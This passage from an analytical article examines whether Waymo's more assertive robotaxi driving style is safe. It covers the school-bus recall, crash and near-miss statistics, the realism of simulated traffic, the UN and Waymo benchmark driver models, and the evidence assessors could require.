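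The most serious example concerns school buses. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025. Its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), says the inquiry followed a media report that one of the company's cars had failed to stop and remain stopped for a bus.

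According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymos that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would, in certain circumstances, set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who defended the company's overall record with pedestrians but acknowledged that the cars' behaviour "should be better".

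The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* cites at least 19 incidents reported by Austin's largest school district and links them to the more assertive style. The link is plausible because leaving early after stopping for a bus resembles the rolling start at the crosswalk. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applies to software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. People had noticed the assertive driving by June, so the timing suggests something more specific went wrong in August.

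The car was not necessarily copying the drivers around it, either. In one case, described in a letter from the Austin district that Government Technology quoted, a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road. It then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. Driving more like the humans there would have been safer.

Waymo installed the update by November 17, but Austin school officials reported at least three more incidents afterward, according to The Washington Times (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining another incident from January 12, 2026, along with similar cases in Austin.

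### The road record

Waymo's latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Regardless of fault, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The table breaks down the injury crashes.

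| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The table doesn't show who hit whom, but the IIHS results suggest that other drivers usually hit the Waymo. If a change in driving style could prevent many more injuries, it would probably do so by preventing these crashes. Pedestrian injuries are already rare, so an assertive style could increase them by more than it could reduce them.

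The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the rate at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and for the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Waymo's analysis and 76% fewer in the IIHS study. Across all four cities in the IIHS study, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

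Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since they have no passengers to hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared. They caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Their evidence on pedestrians is also limited to one crash, and the interval for Waymo's rate runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it.

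Crash statistics leave out near misses. In 2026, CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos of hundreds of incidents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings, which include failures to yield and close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but we can't tell from a collection of incidents whether close calls are more common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, or whether they increased after the change.

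In 2024, Waymo declined to tell NBC Bay Area how often its cars had near misses. The broadcaster obtained more than 200 complaints about self-driving cars that were sent to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2023. About 30% concerned safety at crosswalks. These complaints came well before the first reports that Waymo's cars had become more assertive.

A collision in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026 raises the question of whether a robotaxi should have been going more slowly before a child appeared, even if it reacted perfectly afterwards. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NTSB says the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. On a dry road, a car needs at least 4.1 metres to stop from that speed, but only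 1.4 metres from 10 mph.

### Why the crash rate can't isolate style

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways besides style. They have sensors facing in every direction and never drive drunk or look at a phone. Their crash rate could be low despite their style, and a different style might lower or raise it. Comparing crash rates before and after the change in style doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Waymo also updated other software and expanded into new areas.

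Raw crash counts are even less useful. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

The published percentages have barely changed. An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93% now. Nearly four-fifths of the miles in the current total were driven after that analysis, so a large increase in pedestrian injuries is unlikely, but a moderate one could easily go undetected in these figures.

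If assertive cars injured pedestrians 50% more often than cautious ones, even a well-designed trial that split its miles equally between the two styles would need about 190 pedestrian injury crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At seven crashes per 271.3 million miles, that would take more than 7 billion miles. Waymo was driving a little over 4 million miles a week at the end of 2025, so the trial would last about 35 years at that pace.

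The comparison also leaves out some crashes that a driving style might cause. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a Waymo pulls out assertively and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count against Waymo.

Judging who caused each crash helps somewhat. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, after people had noticed the new style, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but less informative about crashes in which the Waymo had the right of way and surprised someone.

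Waymo could get an answer much sooner by measuring conflicts instead of injuries, because conflicts happen every day and the cars' sensors already record them. It could assign the two driving styles at random to cars on the same streets, then compare how often drivers behind them brake hard and how much time separates the cars from pedestrians at crosswalks.

### Who carries the risk

The people who gain from assertive driving aren't always those who face the added risk. If a car moves off two seconds earlier at a crosswalk, its passenger and the drivers behind save that time, but a pedestrian who drops something and turns back may be hit. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Often, then, there is nobody in the car to benefit, though the company still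 does because the car reaches its next customer sooner.

A cautious car also affects other people, mostly by delaying them, as when drivers get stuck behind it. Because a pedestrian who is hit can be injured or killed, a small increase in pedestrian risk is harder to justify than these delays, even if total crashes fall because fewer cars run into each other at low speed.

Abrupt braking puts the people inside the car at risk. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, based on workplace-safety records that TechCrunch obtained. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Zoox's test drivers said that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that weren't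 there. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that 11 of the 2025 injuries happened during testing for Waymo, largely because of hard braking.

None of these injuries count in Waymo's crash comparison, which covers only miles without a human driver and only crashes involving contact with the car. They also don't show whether cars should be more assertive, because braking hard may be the right choice when a child is in the way and is a perception fault when nothing is there. A less assertive car that slows early near children would be safer for them and gentler on its passengers.

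### Styles that the driver selects

Waymo chooses how its robotaxis drive, but some consumer systems let the driver make part of that choice. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, has several speed profiles. In October 2025, Tesla added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile.

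NHTSA told Reuters that month that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. This makes the driver accountable for the choice of profile, but it doesn't show whether the profile is safe. Other road users can't tell which profile a Tesla is using, so having several could make the cars harder to predict.

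Tesla, like Waymo, has not shown that reinforcement learning produced these differences in style. Crash rates for each profile would be useful, but drivers who choose Mad Max probably also differ from other drivers in where they drive and how closely they supervise the car, so a fair comparison would have to account for both.

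## What a style mismatch does to the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in a particular city. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects people at night, gives way where it should and stops safely if a sensor fails. Developers rely on simulation for evidence about situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test on the road.

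Regulators already ask for arguments of this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. Manufacturers must document why the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval authority uses spot checks and tests to verify that the argument is strong enough. The European Commission says its assessment of fully automated vehicles "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use.

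*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano, 2023) describes simulated collision tests as one part of Waymo's safety case. Another part is "drivership", or whether the car behaves as a good citizen of the road, which can matter even when it doesn't affect crash risk. A style mismatch is relevant to both parts and can also make the simulated tests less informative than they look.

### Whether the simulated partners react as people do

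A simulation without crashes is evidence that a policy is safe on real streets only if the simulated road users behave enough like real ones. This matters most for assertive policies, because a car that goes first relies on the pedestrian to stay back, while one that waits until the pedestrian has crossed depends little on what the pedestrian does. If simulated pedestrians stay back more reliably than real ones, the test makes the assertive car look safer than it is.

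Collision rates depend heavily on the other cars in the simulation, as the earlier comparisons of self-play and replay showed. Even Cornelisse and colleagues' cars, which were anchored to 30 minutes of human driving, collided ten times as often in replay (2.0% of runs) as among copies of themselves (0.2%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the cars would crash on a road.

A model of human drivers isn't necessarily a better partner. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), researchers checked their own replica of a published driver model against 3,279 lane changes by human drivers. In the same conditions as those drivers, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic margins in the rest.

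A natural response is to test planners in better traffic, which Chang and colleagues tried with SPACeR, their self-play cars anchored to a large imitation model. They tested 38 planners, of which 18 were self-play policies, ten scored many candidate paths and picked the best, and ten were based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The last two groups ranged from cautious to aggressive, and the desired time headway in the IDM group ranged from 2.5 seconds down to 0.8. Each planner drove through the same scenes in log replay, among SPACeR cars, and among cars controlled by CAT-K, the imitation model. The researchers scored every drive for safety and progress, then measured how well the scores from different kinds of traffic agreed.

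Test scores agreed less with the replay scores when the surrounding cars were driven by SPACeR than when they were driven by CAT-K. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that testing with SPACeR is more realistic. But erratic traffic could also lower the agreement, and CAT-K has the higher realism score.

The choice of planners also makes the result harder to interpret. Some of the self-play policies received a small reward for colliding, and one path-scoring planner had its collision check switched off. Almost any traffic can show that these are worse than a careful planner, but an assessor usually has to choose between planners that are all fairly good. The self-play planners also trained in the same simulator as the SPACeR cars, so they may predict those cars more easily. A better test would compare each ranking with how the planners perform among live human drivers, for instance people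 in linked driving simulators.

### Smaller margins without more crashes

A policy can become more aggressive while its simulated crash count stays at zero. For example, two versions of a car might clear a crosswalk ahead of pedestrians, one by an average of 2 seconds and the other by an average of 1 second, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds across runs. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the second version should hit someone about 0.3 times in 10,000 runs, so most tests of that size would find no collisions with either version.

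If delays and sensor errors on a real road raised the standard deviation to 0.4 seconds, the version with the 2-second margin would still almost never hit anyone, but the other would hit someone about 62 times in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and real margins need not follow a normal curve so far from the average. But the example shows how a test can miss a large difference in risk when the simulator is less variable than the street.

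Developers can reasonably argue that an automated car doesn't need the safety margins human drivers do, because it reacts faster and monitors the road continuously. This is a good argument for smaller gaps behind another car, where most of the risk depends on the follower's reactions. It is weaker at a crosswalk, where the risk also depends on the pedestrian's reactions. A developer who relies on fast reactions should therefore show that the smaller margin is still safe with realistic delays, worn brakes and pedestrians who stumble.

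### Policies tuned to the test

Developers often choose among many versions of a policy by running them all through the same simulator. This favours versions that happen to suit that simulator, even if nobody intends to game the test.

Part of the problem is luck. If 20 versions all have a true collision rate of 1%, and each drives 1,000 runs, the typical version will have about ten collisions, but the best will usually have about five. A developer who reports only the best version's score therefore reports about half the true collision rate. Testing that version again on new scenes corrects this.

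New scenes don't help if the simulated people in them behave as they did in training. A policy that has learned that pedestrians always step back when a car speeds up will do well in every scene where they do. The cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained against replayed traffic had this kind of advantage in replay, where they had fewer at-fault collisions than among copies of themselves.

An assessor can keep some pedestrian models secret from the developer and test the policy with them. If the policy scores much lower than it did with familiar models, that is a reason to check what it had been relying on, though the secret model might also be unrealistic. Secrecy becomes less effective over time, because a developer who keeps submitting new versions learns something from each result.

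### Evidence from an older version

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. A company can change a fleet's driving style with an update, and with reward conditioning it may only need to enter different reward weights, without changing the network. Crash records from before the change then reflect the old driving style.

Most of the software stays the same after an update, and companies can rerun their simulated tests before release. This is reassuring if the tests measure driving style, but if they count only collisions, a new version that leaves half as much room at crosswalks could pass all of them.

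UNECE requires manufacturers to keep safety under review throughout a vehicle type's life, and they remain responsible for it after approval. In April 2026, OICA, the international carmakers' association, proposed in *UN R157* that manufacturers monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authorities, which would share information about remedies within 14 days. This would help regulators find out about a harmful update sooner, but only after it had caused incidents.

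### The careful and competent driver

An assessor needs a benchmark to judge whether a car is acceptably safe. Several rules use a careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't set a reaction time or braking rate for this standard. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests reading "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling critical situations well. It also warns that cars matching an overly careful reference driver would be less useful as transport.

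UN Regulation No. 157 does give numbers, in two models of a competent and careful driver. Either model can help determine whether a collision was preventable. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The table shows how they handle a cut-in.

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
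| What starts the response | the other car moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the two cars' speeds and positions indicate a possible collision |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), if time to collision is under 2 s | up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a collision is close |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full braking | 12.65 m/s³ |

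At 60 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres during the first model's delay and 12.5 metres during the second's. If the model driver avoids the collision, the automated car must avoid it too.

UN negotiators have also been working on a regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems, and aimed to adopt it in June 2026. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, audits of how the company manages safety, and monitoring of cars in use.

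### The UN's model drivers against real ones

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over.

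Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it responded, by a median of half a second, and crashed in three, all involving cars that moved sideways quickly. Model 1's delay is the same however fast the other car cuts in, while people tend to respond sooner in more urgent situations. Model 2 never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds overall, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

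Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first UN benchmark model, which leaves smaller margins than these drivers did, isn't competent and careful, and that the second, which leaves larger margins, seems overly careful. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the first benchmark with a car that brakes later than the human drivers around it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to model 1, because the human sample included only drivers who avoided a crash and so left out those who reacted too late. But the sample came from 685 events, only three of which were crashes, so this selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The sample also left out drivers who steered away, since neither model can steer.

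### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo (2022) argues that no fixed reaction time can represent human drivers, because reaction time depends on what the driver expected and how suddenly the surprise came. The first of Waymo's own benchmark models, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, a level of attention that no real driver keeps up all the time.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In each, another road user did something unexpected and the tested driver had to respond.

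| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo released these results in 2022, and Scanlon and colleagues published them through the engineering society SAE in April 2026. The software had the lower injury risk in every conflict where it and the benchmark differed, which is more persuasive than the fact that it avoided two more collisions. But 16 conflicts in one suburban area are a small sample, and Waymo built both the car and the benchmark.

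In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond, while ReD also simulates how they would brake or swerve, and how they would change their mind as events unfold. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check it.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver predicts how the scene might develop, assuming at first that others will follow the rules. When events depart from what the driver expects and prefers, a measure of surprise builds up. Once it passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. In one run, a car ahead braked hard, and the simulated driver took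 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake.

The researchers tuned the model on two situations and then tested it on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path without yielding. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human drivers' times in a simulator. This is good evidence that the model resembles attentive drivers, at least when there is one other vehicle. None of the three situations included a pedestrian.

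A model can drive like people without being careful. When an oncoming car drifted straight towards them, most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut this to 52%. In the right-turn test, the model avoided nearly every collision once the researchers removed its assumption that other drivers follow the rules. Both changes made the model safer and less like human drivers. An assessor who uses ReD as a standard has to decide whether a careful and competent driver should share the failures of ordinary attentive drivers.

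### Conflicts that the car creates

All these benchmarks mainly test what happens after somebody else has caused a conflict. A car's crash rate depends on two things:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

A car that enters one conflict every 1,000 miles and avoids a crash in 99% of them crashes once every 100,000 miles. A car that enters ten conflicts every 1,000 miles and avoids a crash in 99.5% of them crashes five times every 100,000 miles. The second car scores higher on a collision-avoidance benchmark but crashes five times as often.

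As Scanlon and colleagues state, NIEON is also limited because it inherits the tested car's behaviour before the conflict, including its speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. The automated car reacts in 0.3 seconds, the reference driver takes 1 second, and both brake at 7 m/s². At 10 m/s, both stop in time. At 15 m/s, the automated car hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s and the reference driver hits them at 13.5 m/s. The higher speed causes a collision, yet the automated car now outperforms its benchmark, when at 10 m/s it only matched it.

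This is acceptable in a test meant to measure only collision avoidance, and Waymo has other tests. In an earlier study of the same fatal crashes, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict. The software didn't repeat those drivers' mistakes, such as running a red light, but the study can't show how often it would cause kinds of conflict that human drivers rarely cause.

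Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. This use needs its own validation, because another vehicle's unexpected move started the conflict in all three situations that Schumann and colleagues compared with human data. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests in general focus on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving.

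### How many miles without a death

Road miles avoid the problem of unrealistic partners, but deaths are so rare that it takes a very long time to learn much from them. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

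e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, counted 7,314 pedestrian deaths in 2023, when Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles, or one death per 444 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is lower, a company would need 3 × 444 million, or about 1.3 billion, miles without a pedestrian death. With one death, it would need about 2.1 billion. To show that the rate is at least 80% lower, it would need 6.7 billion miles with no deaths.

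Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Even if no pedestrian had died in that distance, the upper bound on its pedestrian death rate would be one per 90 million miles, nearly five times the national rate. An average human driver would have a 54% chance of covering the same distance without killing a pedestrian.

Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 1.3 billion miles in about five years. If the company changed the car's driving style every month and counted only the miles since the last change, it would have about 17 million miles for each version, and the bound would be about 80 times the national rate.

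The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes motorways, where there are few pedestrians, while Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Human drivers on those roads probably kill pedestrians at a higher rate per mile than the national rate, so fewer miles might be enough. Discarding all earlier miles after each update is also too strict if most of the software hasn't changed. How much of the old record still counts is a matter of judgement, which is one reason to measure whether the driving style changed.

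A simulator can easily cover a billion miles, and the same formula then gives a very low bound, but only for driving among simulated pedestrians. More simulated miles reduce the uncertainty due to chance but don't make the pedestrians more realistic.

### What near misses can add

Counting near misses would produce an answer much sooner than the trial described earlier, which needs 190 injury crashes and more than 7 billion miles of driving. If close calls with pedestrians happened once every 10,000 miles, 190 of them would occur in 1.9 million miles, which Waymo drives in about half a week.

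Near misses may be weak evidence about injuries. Olleja and colleagues also simulated their 38 near-crashes with a driver who did nothing, and in 14 of them the cars still didn't touch. Experts had reviewed all 38 and labelled them near-crashes, so a count of such events mixes crashes that a driver avoided with situations that only looked dangerous.

Speed also matters, because a car that passes one second after a pedestrian has left its path has the same post-encroachment time at 5 m/s as at 15 m/s, but nine times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. A useful measure would therefore estimate how likely a collision would have been if someone had reacted slightly later, and how severe the injuries would have been. Waymo did part of this for 6.1 million miles of test drives in 2019, counting 18 actual contacts and another 29 that simulation predicted would have happened if the test driver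 hadn't taken over.

Near-miss counts can make an intimidating driving style look safer than it is. In the encounters that Pu and colleagues generated, conflicts became more frequent as speed rose, but pedestrians also yielded more to fast, close cars. If a car's style makes people jump back or give up on crossing, some measures will record a comfortable margin or no encounter. Counting how often pedestrians stop, retreat or run would detect some of this intimidation.

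Robotaxis have been in too few injury crashes for anyone to check well yet whether near misses predict injuries. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, for example, are too few to show whether software versions with more near misses also hurt more people. Researchers can study the link in human traffic, but the same margin between two road users may carry a different risk when one of them reacts faster than a person. So near misses are much better for comparing two versions of a car on the same streets than for predicting how many people either version will injure.

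### What an assessor could ask for

A developer could report driving style separately for crosswalks, junctions, merges and other common situations, giving the car's headways, accepted gaps, braking and how often it goes first. Each figure needs a named human comparison, such as attentive drivers on the same streets. Averages can hide aggressive driving at a few crosswalks if the car is very cautious at most of them, so the closest 1% of encounters would be more informative. The report should also include how many conflicts the car enters per mile and how well it gets out of them.

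Measurements of the margins a car leaves around pedestrians should cover time, distance and speed, including the car's speed past places where a person could be hidden. They should also include how pedestrians respond, because a car that frightens people off the road could otherwise appear to leave larger margins.

A reasonable set of pedestrian models would include replayed pedestrians, cautious and reckless ones, and a model with human limits on sight and movement. At least one would be a model the developer has never used. The worst result matters more than the average, because an average can hide a policy's dependence on one kind of pedestrian. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) also describes driver models from the EU project BERTHA that aim to represent the diversity of human driving. Computing time is a weak excuse for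 using only one kind of traffic. At the speeds Chang and colleagues report, SPACeR could simulate traffic for 10,000 scenes in 47 seconds, and a large imitation model could do so in about seven and a half minutes, not counting the time to run the car's own software.

After each update, the developer should repeat the tests, running the old and new versions through the same scenes with the same simulated people, and report changes in margins even if neither version crashes. If the closest encounters with pedestrians have become closer, the developer should explain why before releasing the update. The developer should then introduce it on a small part of the fleet and compare its near misses with those of the older version on the same streets.
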